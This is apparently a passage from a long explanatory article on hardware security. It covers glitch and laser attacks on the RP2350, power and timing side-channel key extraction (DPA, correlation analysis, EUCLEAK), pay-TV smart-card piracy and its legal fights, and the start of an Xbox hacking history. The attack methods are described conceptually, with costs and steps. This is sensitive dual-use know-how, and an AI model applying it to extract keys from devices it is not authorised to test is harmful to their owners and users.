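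Raspberry Pi's contest tested many of these defences at once. The RP2350 has four glitch detectors and a coprocessor that repeats checks and inserts random delays. The contest chip ran only signed code, which locked access to a 128-bit secret at start-up. Raspberry Pi helped contestants by publishing the boot ROM's code, and a partner firm, Hextree, designed a test board with easy access to the power supply. The rules promised a single $20,000 prize, but Raspberry Pi paid all four winners the full amount.

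Aedan Cullen exploited one of the defences. When the chip starts, it reads its security settings from one-time-programmable memory. To catch power faults, it first reads a known "guard" value and continues only if the value is correct. Cullen cut the memory's power just after this read. The memory then kept returning the guard value, which the chip accepted as its settings. That value happens to switch on a second set of processor cores and allow debugging, which gives an outsider access to the secret. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the equipment costs well under $1,000.

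Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to skip one instruction in the code that handles a reboot request, which made the chip run an unsigned program. The function that accepts the request was protected against faults, but the next function was written on the assumption that its inputs were safe. Muench and colleagues add that the glitch detectors were calibrated for the chip's main 150 MHz clock, but this code runs on a slower one.

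Kévin Courdesses built a laser system to avoid setting off the detectors. IOActive points out that the chip has only four of them, so a local fault can miss them all. *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (Courdesses, 2025) explains that a single laser fault bypassed secure boot by making the chip check the signature on a genuine program and then run a different one. Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired separately, used two electromagnetic pulses to stop the chip from locking part of its memory. Hextree also found that measurements from outside could reveal the random delays.

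IOActive's winning entry used an ion beam and a microscope to image the stored bits, although it could not yet tell apart the two bits in each pair. Keysight estimates that this takes several days per chip, at $400 to $600 an hour for a machine and its operator. The two voltage attacks are more worrying for mass use because, according to Keysight, someone could build either into a modchip, a small added circuit that typically costs under $100.

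Raspberry Pi said it had overestimated the effectiveness of its glitch detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults and the cost of a laser attack. About a year after launch, it released a revision called A4, which had a new boot ROM and changed the wiring around the one-time-programmable memory. According to *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, these changes fixed the four weaknesses that relied on faults but not the one IOActive found. The company withdrew its unsold stock of the original version, but by then it had sold more than half a million boards carrying the RP2350.

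In September 2026, about 14 months after A4 came out, Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) reported extracting a secret from it. The researchers recorded the faint light that working transistors give off, which helped them find a register that can override the chip's permanent ban on debugging. They then used laser pulses to set two of that register's bits while the glitch detectors were at maximum sensitivity. The attack required opening the chip and used about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. A cheaper laser might also work, but no one has published an attack on A4 as cheap as the voltage glitches that broke the original.

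## How did power measurements reveal smart-card keys, and how did the industry respond?

A side-channel attack only measures a chip from outside while it works normally, so meshes and glitch detectors have nothing to detect. On smart cards, measuring power consumption has been the most productive approach.

A chip's transistors are switches, and each one draws a little current when it changes state. To put a byte on a bus, for example, many processors charge every wire that carries a 1, so a byte with seven 1s takes slightly more power than a byte with two. Teaching slides from Georgia Tech cover 51,200 power readings, all from the same moment in a chip's work. The readings form nine groups, one for each possible number of 1s in a byte, from zero to eight. In other circuits, the power depends on how many bits change between one value and the next.

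The attacker puts a small resistor in the card's supply line and records the voltage across it, which is easy because the card draws its power from the reader. Engineers call the recording of one operation a trace. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) put the price of an adequate recorder at under $400. A coil held near the chip picks up much the same information from the chip's magnetic field.

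### Reading a key from one trace

A single power trace is sometimes enough to reveal a key. To sign a message with RSA, a chip raises a number to a secret exponent. A simple method works through the exponent's binary digits, squaring the running result at each digit and also multiplying it by the original number if the digit is 1. For the exponent 13, which is 1101 in binary, the chip squares and multiplies, squares and multiplies, only squares, then squares and multiplies. If squaring looks different from multiplying on the trace, the attacker can read off the exponent. *Attacking smartcards*, a set of lecture slides by Poll, shows such a trace.

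Kocher and colleagues called this simple power analysis. They considered it fairly easy to prevent by writing code that takes the same steps whatever the key is, although this can make the code much slower. Code whose steps depend on a secret can also leak it through timing alone. If a program compares two values byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch, its running time shows how many leading bytes matched. Attackers later used this weakness on the Xbox 360.

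### Reading a key from a thousand traces

Differential power analysis (DPA) works even when the chip always takes the same steps and random noise hides the effect of the data. It recovers the key one small piece at a time. AES, today's standard symmetric cipher, has a key of at least 16 bytes. Early in an encryption, the chip combines each byte of the input with one byte of the key and looks up the result in a fixed table. The table's output therefore depends on one input byte, which the attacker knows, and one key byte, which the attacker wants. The attack has five steps:

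1. Record the power use for, say, 1,000 encryptions of different known inputs under the same key.
2. Guess the key byte.
3. For each trace, calculate what the table's output would have been if the guess were right, and note one bit of it.
4. Put the traces with a predicted 1 in one pile and those with a predicted 0 in another, average each pile, and subtract one average from the other.
5. Do the same for all 256 possible guesses, and keep the one that separates the averages most.

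If the guess is right, the chip handled a 1 in every trace of the first pile and a 0 in every trace of the second, so the difference between the two averages spikes at the moment the chip handled that bit. If the guess is wrong, the predictions are right only about half the time, so both piles contain a similar mix of 1s and 0s and the difference between their averages is close to zero. For a 16-byte key, the attacker tests 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸ whole keys. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated the method on DES, an older cipher, where each piece of the key has six bits and 64 possible values.

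Averaging cancels out random noise but not the effect of the bit. In one measurement, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamps, several times less than the typical variation between traces. If that variation had a standard deviation of 200 microamps, the averages of two piles of 500 traces would differ by about 200 × √(2/500), or 13 microamps, by chance alone, so a difference of 40 would stand out.

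With DPA, an attacker no longer needed most of the detailed knowledge of the target that Kömmerling and Kuhn had thought a cheap attack from outside required. The attacker does not need to know when the chip handles the chosen bit, because the spike shows the moment. When Kocher (1998) announced the technique, his company, Cryptography Research, had tried it on a large number of smart cards and found every one vulnerable. By the time of the 1999 paper, the company had extracted keys from almost 50 products, including some that were not smart cards.

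Good cipher design can help an attacker who measures power. In *An Operation-Based Metric for CPA Resistance*, Pan, den Hartog and de Vink (2008) simulated attacks on four common operations. With simpler operations, some wrong key guesses produced misleading peaks. The AES table produced none. Its designers had made it highly irregular to resist mathematical attacks, so a slightly wrong guess gives completely different predictions.

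### How many traces does an attacker need?

Later attackers usually replaced the two piles with correlation power analysis. For each guess, they predict the number of 1s in the whole byte and calculate how closely the predictions follow the measured power. The result is a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if the power rises exactly in line with the prediction. The standard textbook, *Power Analysis Attacks* by Mangard, Oswald and Popp (2007), has a section on estimating how many traces an attack needs. The usual formula is:

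*N* = 3 + 8 (*z* / ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)))²

The formula comes from a standard result in statistics. For a correlation *r* measured from *N* traces, the quantity ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√(*N* − 3). The attacker has to tell the right guess, with correlation ρ, from a wrong one, with correlation close to 0. Both values of this quantity vary, so their difference has a standard deviation of √(2/(*N* − 3)). The formula gives the *N* at which the expected difference is *z* standard deviations. With *z* = 3.719, the right guess shows a higher correlation than any particular wrong one 99.99% of the time.

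A correlation of 0.1 then requires about 2,750 traces, and a correlation of 0.01 about 277,000. In general, when the correlation is ten times smaller, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many traces. Even so, an attacker can collect 277,000 traces in under eight hours from a card that performs ten encryptions a second.

### The contest over countermeasures

The most direct defence is to hide the signal, either by making the chip's power use more even or by adding noise. Kocher and colleagues pointed out that designers cannot reduce the signal to zero, and that heavy shielding makes a device larger and more expensive. If noise already dominates the measurement, doubling the noise halves the correlation, so the attacker needs four times as many traces.

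Designers also randomise timing, for instance by inserting dummy operations, so that the same step happens at a different moment in each trace and the averages blur. Attackers respond by realigning the traces with software. Kocher and colleagues had seen several vulnerable products pass reviews in which the testers didn't try hard enough to realign the traces. They advised makers to let testers switch off the random timing and measure how much the chip leaked without it.

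Masking goes further by randomizing each value in the chip. To protect a secret bit, the chip generates a random bit on every run, flips the secret bit if the random bit is 1, and stores the two results separately. These two stored bits are called shares. Each share alone is random, so the chip's power use while handling it is unrelated to the secret. In every trace, the attacker has to combine measurements from the moments when the chip handles each share. Kocher and colleagues had already described this method in 1999 as high-order DPA.

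The order of masking is the number of shares an attacker can observe without learning anything, so two shares give first-order masking and three give second-order. When the noise is high, combining measurements roughly multiplies their correlations. If each share alone had a correlation of 0.1 with the power, the correlation would be about 0.01 for an attack on two shares and about 0.001 for three. The formula then gives 277,000 traces for two shares and about 28 million for three. Bottinelli and Bos (2015), in *Computational Aspects of Correlation Power Analysis*, confirm that attacks on protected devices often require many millions of traces.

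This protection requires extra time or circuitry and a constant supply of random numbers. The chip must also keep the shares apart. If one share overwrites the other in the same register, the number of bits that change equals the number of 1s in the secret, and an ordinary attack works again.

Protocols can also limit what the attacker collects. Kocher and colleagues proposed that both parties to a transaction regularly replace their shared key with a hash of it, which makes partial knowledge of the old key useless. A counter can limit how many times the card uses each key. Replacing keys this way requires both parties to stay synchronized, and it does not suit a signature key whose matching public key other people already rely on.

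The number of traces per key has to be very small, because attackers found ways to succeed with fewer. In a template attack, the attacker first measures a similar chip whose keys they control and builds a statistical profile of its power use for each value of a key byte. They then compare the target's traces with these profiles, which takes far fewer measurements of the target than DPA. Kocher and colleagues reported that an automated form of this attack found DES keys from most smart cards with fewer than 15 traces. Neural networks can now learn the profiles directly from raw traces, including how to correct for random timing and combine shares, but they still need training data from a chip that behaves like the target.

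### Licences and laboratories

Cryptography Research worked with card makers on the problem for about a year and a half before announcing it. The firm patented many of the basic countermeasures and licensed them to chipmakers. For card makers, protecting against power analysis therefore meant paying licence fees as well as using a slower or larger chip. The memory company Rambus bought Cryptography Research in 2011 for about $340 million.

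Buyers cannot tell whether a card leaks, so the industry relies on laboratories. Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, an accredited laboratory attacks the chip and a government body certifies the result. *Update on MIFARE DESFire (MF3ICD40)* (2011), from the Dutch chipmaker NXP, says that products certified at the scheme's "EAL 4+" level must resist side-channel attacks. A laboratory can prove that a chip leaks but can never rule out a leak, because its staff can only try the methods they know in the time they have.

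### Breaks in products on sale

KeeLoq is a cipher with a 64-bit key that many garage-door and car remotes used. Each remote has its own key, which the manufacturer derives from a master key stored in every receiver. In 2008, Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues, in *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World*, recovered a remote's key in a few minutes from only ten power traces. They also extracted the master key from a receiver. Anyone with that key could clone a remote from a distance after overhearing at most two of its messages, so the power analysis had to be done only once to break every remote that relied on the same master key. The attack took about two years to develop and required overcoming many practical and theoretical problems, according to *KeeLoq and Side-Channel Analysis* (Paar, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2009), although its final form looks simple.

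The MIFARE DESFire MF3ICD40, a contactless card from NXP, was a harder target. It used triple DES, a stronger version of DES, and had some protection against power analysis. It served as a ticket on Czech railways and on public transport in San Francisco and the Australian state of Victoria. In 2011, Oswald and Paar recovered its full 112-bit key with about $3,000 of equipment (*Breaking Mifare DESFire MF3ICD40*).

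A contactless card has no supply wire to tap, because it draws its power from the reader's radio field. Oswald and Paar measured the field with a probe and built a circuit to separate the card's small fluctuations from the reader's stronger signal. They found that the time for one DES operation varied between 6.9 and 9.1 microseconds in regular steps, which suggested that the card was inserting up to eight dummy rounds at random. So they compared the frequencies in short segments of each trace, which depend less on exact timing. The attack then needed about 250,000 traces, which took seven hours to collect. Without the frequency method, it needed about 350,000, so the random timing had delayed the attacker by only a few hours.

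The card also had an unprotected internal bus, which carried the key to the encryption circuit before each operation. Oswald and Paar tried a template attack on this transfer. With only 4,000 traces, it took minutes to narrow the key down enough to search the remaining possibilities. But they had built and tested the attack's profiles on the same card. The profiles did not work on other cards because those cards behaved too differently, which is a common obstacle to template attacks.

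NXP stressed that the card was nine years old and had never been certified, and offered to help customers move to its certified successor, the DESFire EV1. One broken card did more damage if the transport company had given every card the same key.

Mobile SIM cards were also vulnerable. Poll lists COMP128, a cipher used in early SIMs, among the home-made designs that researchers routinely break. Later cards used AES, which nobody has broken mathematically. But Liu, Yu and colleagues showed in *Small Tweaks Do Not Help* (2015) that DPA could extract the keys of 3G and 4G cards from several operators and manufacturers within minutes. The operators' own secret settings did not protect the keys. Poll suggests that, of the main types of card, SIM cards attract professional criminals least and pay-TV cards attract them most.

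### EUCLEAK: a leak that lasted 14 years

The DESFire card was old and uncertified, but a certified chip was also broken. The YubiKey 5 is a small USB device that proves its owner's identity when they log in to a website. It contains an Infineon SLE78, a newer security chip than the one Tarnovsky opened, with two processors and encrypted memory. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted the YubiKey's private keys without opening the chip's package, by measuring how long one step of its calculations took.

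The device signs with a scheme called ECDSA. For each signature, it picks a secret random number *k*, called a nonce, and uses it with the private key *d* to produce two public numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is the hash of the message and *n* is a fixed public number, then:

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

Here "mod *n*" means taking the remainder after division by *n*, and *k*⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* mod *n*. Anyone who learns the nonce *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key, *d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *n*, so the chip must protect every nonce as carefully as the private key.

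To find *k*⁻¹, Infineon's code used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides one number by another, then keeps dividing using the remainders until it reaches the answer. How long each step took depended on the numbers involved, and cryptographers have known since Kocher's work in 1996 that such variation is dangerous. Infineon had added some protection by first multiplying *k* by a random 32-bit mask. But the timings revealed the masked nonce, and a standard algorithm could then find the mask in seconds, because a 32-bit mask has only about four billion possible values.

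Roche worked out the details on a smart card from another company, Feitian, that contained a similar chip and let him load keys of his choice. The card could also check signatures. Checking involves no secrets, so Infineon had left out the mask there, which gave Roche an unprotected version of the same algorithm to study. He built a dictionary of 179 patterns that a step could produce and later used it on the YubiKey, where he did not know the key.

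The project took two years, with long pauses, and Roche gave up in 2023 before resuming in early 2024. In the final attack, he recorded 200 signatures from the YubiKey in about five minutes, found six suitable for his method and recovered the key from five of them, or one success per 40 signatures recorded. The analysis took about 24 hours, mostly spent matching patterns by hand, and he estimated that automation would cut it to less than an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche used a more expensive oscilloscope on the YubiKey but was confident that the basic one would have been enough.

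The flaw had gone undetected for more than 14 years, through about 80 certification evaluations at the two highest levels of attack testing. One laboratory carried out all of them, but others missed the problem too. Roche quotes a 2020 academic paper that described the algorithm as safe against side-channel attacks, to its authors' knowledge. He also examined two newer Infineon products, a security chip and a TPM, and found signs of the same code in both. He concluded that every Infineon security chip using the company's signature library was probably vulnerable, from older 90 nm designs to the latest 28 nm ones. Moving to smaller transistors did not remove the flaw, because each new generation inherited the software. In 2017, other researchers had found a separate flaw in Infineon's library that made it generate weak RSA keys.

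Infineon had a working fix by July 2024, a mask as long as the nonce. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, had already replaced Infineon's library with its own in firmware version 5.7 that May. But nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware after sale, and Roche says the same is true of most products with these chips, so older devices stay vulnerable until someone replaces them. He still recommended using them because they protect against phishing, which is far more common than an attack that requires stealing the device and measuring it with an oscilloscope.

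A thief would have to take the device, cut open its plastic case, make the measurements and return it looking undamaged. In many cases they would also need the victim's password. They would have to repeat the measurements for each account, because each has its own key. An owner attacking their own device can skip the hardest of these steps. For example, if a TPM with this flaw held an ECDSA attestation key, its owner could take as long as they needed to measure the chip and copy the key.

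*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a project at the security company NCC Group to reproduce EUCLEAK. Side channels also help attackers aim faults, as in Ledger Donjon's 2026 attack on the RP2350.

### Which products held?

The countermeasures have largely succeeded for standard symmetric ciphers on certified cards, where an attack that once took a thousand traces may now take millions. They did much worse in cheap products that stayed in use for many years without independent testing, such as KeeLoq remotes and the first DESFire cards. The failures in certified chips have mostly been in public-key signatures, where a single overlooked step can reveal the key. Before EUCLEAK, Roche's company, NinjaLab, had broken the signature code of an older NXP chip in Google's Titan login key, with about ten hours of access to the device.

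Forcing an attacker to collect millions of traces protects a device much better against a thief than against its owner. At the DESFire attack's rate of about ten traces a second, 28 million traces would take 32 days. Someone who has borrowed a login key for an hour cannot wait that long, but the owner of a console or a server can. Designers who expect the owner to attack therefore have more to gain from changing keys often, or limiting how many times the chip uses each one, than from adding noise. This is harder with an attestation key, which has to sign many statements, unless the maker regularly certifies new keys.

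## How long did pay-TV smart cards hold out?

A satellite sends the same signal to every dish in its range, including those of people who have not paid. Pay-TV companies therefore scramble the picture and give each subscriber a smart card. Engineers call this system conditional access. To unscramble the picture, the receiver needs a short number called a control word, which changes every few seconds. The card supplies each control word, but only for channels the subscriber has paid for.

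VideoCrypt came into use in Europe in 1989, and British Sky Broadcasting (BSkyB) scrambled its analogue channels with it until October 2001. The system cut each line of the picture at one of 256 points and swapped the two pieces. Kuhn (1996), in *Some technical details about Videocrypt*, explains that the broadcaster sent 32-byte messages in the first lines of the TV signal, which viewers do not see. About every 2.5 seconds, the smart card put one of these messages through a secret function and gave the decoder the result, a 60-bit control word. The decoder used this word to work out the cut points for the next 2.5 seconds. The messages also carried commands that switched channels on or off for particular cards, with a short signature to stop pirates from writing their own.

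The card held all the important secrets, so if pirates broke it, BSkyB could post every subscriber a new card with a different secret function and leave the decoders in place.

### BSkyB's cards

The earliest attacks did not require extracting the card's secrets. Anderson and Kuhn describe early pay-TV cards that could open every channel until the broadcaster sent signals to switch off those the subscriber had not paid for. The card needed a higher voltage to change its memory, and received it through a separate contact. Subscribers covered the contact with tape so that the card could not record the signals, then cancelled their subscriptions and kept watching. Later cards generated the voltage internally.

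In early 1993, somebody obtained the secret function of BSkyB's 07 card. Several smaller stations lost their protection too, because most of them used the same function with a different key table. Kuhn did not know whether someone at the manufacturer, News Datacom (later NDS), had leaked the function or an outsider had read it from the chip. The 07 card also had a software flaw. If a card reader requested a longer reply than usual, the card sent up to 256 bytes, apparently from its working memory.

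Pirates programmed the function into cheap microcontrollers and sold them as clone cards. The clones ignored commands to switch channels off, so their software was simpler than genuine cards' software and reacted differently to unusual messages. BSkyB exploited this by broadcasting messages that only a genuine card would handle correctly, a tactic known as an electronic countermeasure. Each countermeasure disabled clones, but Kuhn says the pirates found the bug quite easy to fix.

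*Has DSS Been Hacked?* (McCormac, 1995) estimates that there were 500,000 pirate VideoCrypt cards when the system had more than two million subscribers. Nobody could count the cards exactly, but McCormac edited *Hack Watch News* and followed the pirates closely. The piracy forced BSkyB to issue its next card ten months early and to skip the planned 08 card, which was almost identical to the broken 07. BSkyB began distributing the 09 card in February 1994, and when it switched to the new function on 18 May, every clone stopped working.

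BSkyB's 09 card held out for only a few months. Someone sold preliminary code for the card at a London auction in June. By the end of July pirates could reactivate channels on genuine cards, and by about October they had broken the system completely. BSkyB kept using the card for another year.

A feature meant to make the 09 card easier to defend helped pirates break it. BSkyB could send the card small commands over the air, disguised as card numbers, to change its behaviour without posting a replacement. Some of these commands ran deliberately obscure code that a clone with a different processor could not easily imitate. But the pirates recorded the commands and worked out what they did. One fed a byte of the card's memory into the secret function, and another made the card output an intermediate result. By using both and comparing the output with the results for all 256 possible byte values,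 the pirates could read the memory one byte at a time.

BSkyB switched to the 10 card on 31 October 1995. The card had a second chip, designed specially for BSkyB, which pirates could not simply buy. *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7* (Kuhn, 2000) reports that two commercial pirates, one in Ireland and one in Germany, independently reconstructed the chip's function. They kept their results secret, so hobbyists could not copy them.

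*Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, a set of slides by Kuhn, shows another pirate device for the 10 card. Its makers disconnected the card's main processor and connected their own, a DS5002FP, to the custom chip. They did not have to copy the custom chip, but each device used up a genuine card. The DS5002FP is the encrypted-memory chip that Kuhn defeated in a student laboratory. McCormac notes that people routinely copied the programs out of ordinary pirate cards, so pirates had reason to want a secure processor.

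Kuhn writes that specialists also broke the 11 and 12 cards but chose not to make this public. By then BSkyB and NDS had taken successful action against the commercial pirates of the 10 card, and a European directive required member states to outlaw commercial pay-TV cloning by May 2000. The public record probably overstates how long the later cards lasted, because outsiders cannot tell an unbroken card from one broken in private.

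Other broadcasters had similar trouble. Kömmerling and Kuhn report that from about 1994 attackers reverse-engineered almost every type of smart-card processor used in European pay-TV, and later those in American and Asian systems. When designers added their own cryptographic circuits, attackers successfully reconstructed the several thousand transistors involved. Anderson and Kuhn believed that some pirates were already using ion-beam machines to produce pirate cards. Kuhn concluded in the slides that pirates would reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they expected a million dollars in profit.

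### DirecTV and the H card

The American satellite company DirecTV launched in 1994 with cards from the same supplier. In 1995 McCormac reported that pirates had already broken the first generation. Because they had done so quickly, he suspected that the card was the same type as BSkyB's 09.

The next generation, the H card, came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a pirate card cost about $325 to $425. At those prices, selling about 2,700 cards would bring in a million dollars. In an undercover operation, US customs agents sold 3,577 pirate cards, mostly to dealers, before DirecTV disabled the cards in July 1999. Pirates did much of their research in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to operate and selling hacked cards was not a crime.

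The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes how DirecTV and pirates fought over the H card. DirecTV could reprogram cards through the satellite signal, and it first broadcast a program that damaged any card containing pirate code. Pirates responded by making their cards read-only. DirecTV then sent every card a few bytes of new data and reprogrammed the receivers to reject cards without them, so pirates had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again. By November 2000 DirecTV had sent 63 of these updates, and the pirates had realised that the bytes formed a program.

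DirecTV activated the program on Sunday, 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. The program wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that can change only once, which made the card permanently useless. The Register reported thousands of destroyed cards, and the Los Angeles Business Journal reported hundreds of thousands. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* cites an interview in which Christopher Tarnovsky, who later opened the Infineon security chip, took credit for the design. Tarnovsky had been a satellite-TV pirate before working for NDS.

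DirecTV's attack on hacked cards did not stop piracy for long. Dozens of websites were soon selling workarounds, according to Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*. The attack did not affect pirates who used a PC in place of a card, and hacked versions of the newer HU card were already on sale. A DirecTV spokesman called such countermeasures a short-term solution.

In April 2002, DirecTV began replacing every card with a fourth generation. Hackers had compromised all three earlier generations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *L.A. Man Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets Pertaining to 'Smart Card' Technology* (2003), which also says that the new card had cost more than $25 million to develop. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reports that the company planned to send out more than 15 million cards in six months, at a cost of "several tens of millions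 of dollars". The cards cost less than $10 each, but DirecTV also had to pay for postage, printing and customer support.

The man in that case, a 19-year-old student, had stolen secrets of the new card without touching a chip. DirecTV had kept some of the information only on encrypted drives at its own sites, but in August 2002 it gave the secrets to its law firm for a lawsuit. The student worked for a copying service the firm had hired.

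The fourth generation seems to have stayed secure anyway. Satellite Today (2006) quotes a DirecTV executive saying the company's cards had been secure for several years, and DirecTV told investors in its annual report for 2010 that it believed nobody had compromised its current cards. The company had an interest in saying so, and might not have known about a break that was kept private. However, *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All* (Zetter, 2008) reports that satellite piracy had fallen greatly from its peak seven to ten years earlier.

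The new card was only part of the reason for this decline. DirecTV had also seized customer lists from sellers of card equipment, sent the customers more than 170,000 demand letters and filed more than 24,000 lawsuits, according to EFF's *Satellite TV Giant Will No Longer Prosecute Users for Mere Possession*.

### Did a card supplier help the pirates?

Three pay-TV companies sued NDS in 2002 and 2003, accusing it of, among other things, helping pirates or leaking card secrets. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation owned most of NDS, and also owned or was trying to buy several of the plaintiffs' competitors.

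The French company Canal Plus alleged that NDS had cracked its card in a laboratory in Haifa, Israel, and arranged for a hacker website to publish the code. CNN Money's *Satellite Espionage?* (2003) reports that cheap counterfeit cards flooded Italy in late 1999. Pre-tax losses at Telepiù, the Canal Plus service there, grew from $187 million in 1999 to $255 million in 2000. NDS denied the charge, and its chief executive blamed inferior technology and a business plan that did not allow for periodic card replacement or countermeasures, according to TV Technology's *Canal+ Sues NDS for Alleged Anti-Competitive Acts; NDS Plans to Countersue*.

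The case ended in 2003, when News Corporation and Telecom Italia bought Telepiù, before any court had decided whether Canal Plus was right. DirecTV and NDS had accused each other of leaking card technology to hackers, but they dropped their dispute as News Corporation prepared to buy a third of DirecTV's parent company.

EchoStar, which owned the American service Dish Network, took its case against NDS to trial in 2008. Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case* reports that testimony confirmed NDS engineers in Haifa had reverse-engineered satellite-TV cards. NDS said this was standard practice in the industry. Tarnovsky testified that a News Corporation company had hired him to develop software for breaking into a rival's system, and that his first $20,000 arrived in cash hidden inside electronic devices. He denied using the software against Dish, according to the ABA Journal's *Testimony*.

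The jury found that NDS had violated federal and Californian law, but it rejected the racketeering claim and EchoStar's main accusation, which concerned a December 2000 internet posting that had allegedly compromised EchoStar's cards. EchoStar won $1,500 in statutory damages and an injunction. An appeals court then decided that NDS had won overall, and the *Amended Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered EchoStar to pay NDS $17.9 million in legal fees.

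EchoStar therefore did not prove that NDS caused the wave of piracy, but the trial established that a card maker had the staff and equipment to take its competitors' cards apart. According to NDS, Canal Plus had acknowledged taking apart competitors' cards too.

EchoStar replaced more than nine million cards, according to Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008), and sought about $100 million for replacing them, or roughly $11 a card. NDS's lawyers argued that descriptions of the system's weaknesses had been online since 1998. They also cited testimony, reported in Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates' Booty*, that EchoStar's chief executive thought the hardware should "last forever".

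### Attacks that a new card could not fix

VideoCrypt decoders tested for clones by making the card prove that it knew a secret number without revealing it. First-generation decoders did not enforce the result. The decoder also had no memory of previous tests, so a clone could replay answers recorded from a genuine card.

Another attack did not use the card. Neighbouring lines of a picture are usually almost identical, so a computer could try all 256 possible cut points on each line and keep the result that best matched the line above. In 1996 the equipment cost much more than a subscription, and the picture was poor. Digital broadcasts ended this attack because they encrypt the data itself instead of rearranging a visible picture.

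Card sharing proved harder to stop. All genuine VideoCrypt cards gave the same answer to the same message, so one subscriber's card could supply control words to any number of decoders without anyone opening a chip or learning a secret. Sending a 60-bit control word every 2.5 seconds required only 24 bits per second.

Kuhn describes sharing control words for recorded programmes as common practice. One person with a genuine card saved the control words during a broadcast and published them on a web page. Viewers without a card taped the scrambled programme, downloaded the file and used a PC to feed the control words to their decoders. The control words for an hour of television take up less than 11 kilobytes. Kuhn warned that a published file might contain hidden information identifying the card's owner, and suggested combining files from several cards to prevent this.

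Once viewers had permanent internet connections, they could share control words live. One receiver with a genuine card sends each new control word to the others, which use it as if they had their own cards. Replacing all the cards does not stop this, because the person sharing is a paying subscriber and will receive a new one.

### What made later systems harder to attack

To make card sharing harder, later systems tied each card to one receiver. The card encrypts the control word with a key stored in that receiver's main chip, so a copy intercepted between the two is useless in any other receiver. A pirate then has to attack the receiver chip. Internet-connected receivers can also check in with the broadcaster, which can block an account that appears in many places at once.

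Broadcasters also needed a way to recover when pirates extracted keys from a few cards. If all cards share one key for receiving updates, the broadcaster has to replace every card. Giving each card its own key avoids this, but the broadcaster must then send every update separately to millions of cards.

Kuhn proposed a compromise in the same slides. The broadcaster creates 300 keys in ten groups of 30, and each card receives one key from each group. After pirates open some cards, the broadcaster stops using the keys in them. Any card with at least one safe key left can still receive updates, and only the rest need replacing.

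If pirates open *C* cards, the chance that they have found a particular card's key in one group is 1 − (29/30)*ᶜ*. The card needs replacing only if they have found its keys in all ten groups, so the fraction of cards to replace is (1 − (29/30)*ᶜ*)¹⁰. For 20 opened cards this is about 0.08%, or 8,400 cards in a system with ten million. For 40 opened cards it is about 5%, or half a million. The scheme works well when opening a card is expensive, but fails if pirates find a cheap way to read keys from many cards.

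Planned replacement, which NDS had accused Canal Plus of neglecting, addresses that case. If each new card has a different design, the pirates must pay the fixed cost *F* again and recover it before the next replacement. Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002) says that DirecTV had long planned to change its cards periodically. But regular replacement is expensive, and EchoStar's experience suggests that companies may put it off until piracy forces them to do it.

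Many pirates have since switched from attacking cards to restreaming the picture. They pay for a subscription, capture the video after the receiver has unscrambled it, and send it to their own customers over the internet. This takes several million bits per second for each viewer, compared with 24 for VideoCrypt's control words, so it became practical only with cheap broadband. Sat and PC Guy's *The History of Satellite TV Piracy in the UK* describes how British piracy moved from hacked cards to internet networks with thousands of channels. A better card cannot prevent restreaming, because the pirate uses a genuine one. Broadcasters can hide a mark in the picture to find the pirate's account and close it, but the pirate can open another.

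## How were game consoles broken, from the first Xbox to the Switch?

Console makers often sell the machine at a loss and earn the money back on games. Huang (2002) estimated in *Keeping Secrets In Hardware* that Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on each of its first Xbox consoles and earned about $7 on each game from another publisher. He put the break-even point at about 20 games per console. Microsoft might never recover its loss on a customer who played copied games or used the console as a cheap PC. Makers also want to prevent cheating in online games because it drives paying players away.

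Sony's first PlayStation, launched in 1994, checked only the disc. Its drive looked for a signal in a wobbling track that home CD writers could not reproduce. Prado's *Breaking the console* reports that dozens of modchips imitating this signal appeared within a year. With one installed, the processor ran whatever was on the disc.

### The first Xbox

The Xbox, which Microsoft launched in late 2001, was one of the first major consoles to check the software as well as the disc. Microsoft signed every game, the operating system checked the signature, and start-up code checked the operating system. In *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, Steil (2005) explains how this chain of checks failed. Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, whose members wanted to run the free operating system Linux on the console.

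Microsoft built the Xbox in a hurry from PC parts and kept the operating system in a flash memory chip, which an owner could replace. The console therefore needed some initial code that the owner could not change. The safest place for it was inside the processor, but a custom processor would have cost much more than Intel's standard one. Microsoft put the code in a support chip instead, which had room for only 512 bytes. Whenever the console started, this code crossed the circuit board to the processor unencrypted, along with the key for the next program. Microsoft's engineers thought the connection was too fast for anyone to record.

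Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, recorded it and described the work in an MIT memo, *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*. He first copied the flash memory, which contained start-up code that didn't seem to work. The console still started as usual after he overwrote this code, so the real code had to be somewhere else. According to Steil, the code in the flash was an old version that Microsoft had left there by accident, though Huang took it for a clever decoy.

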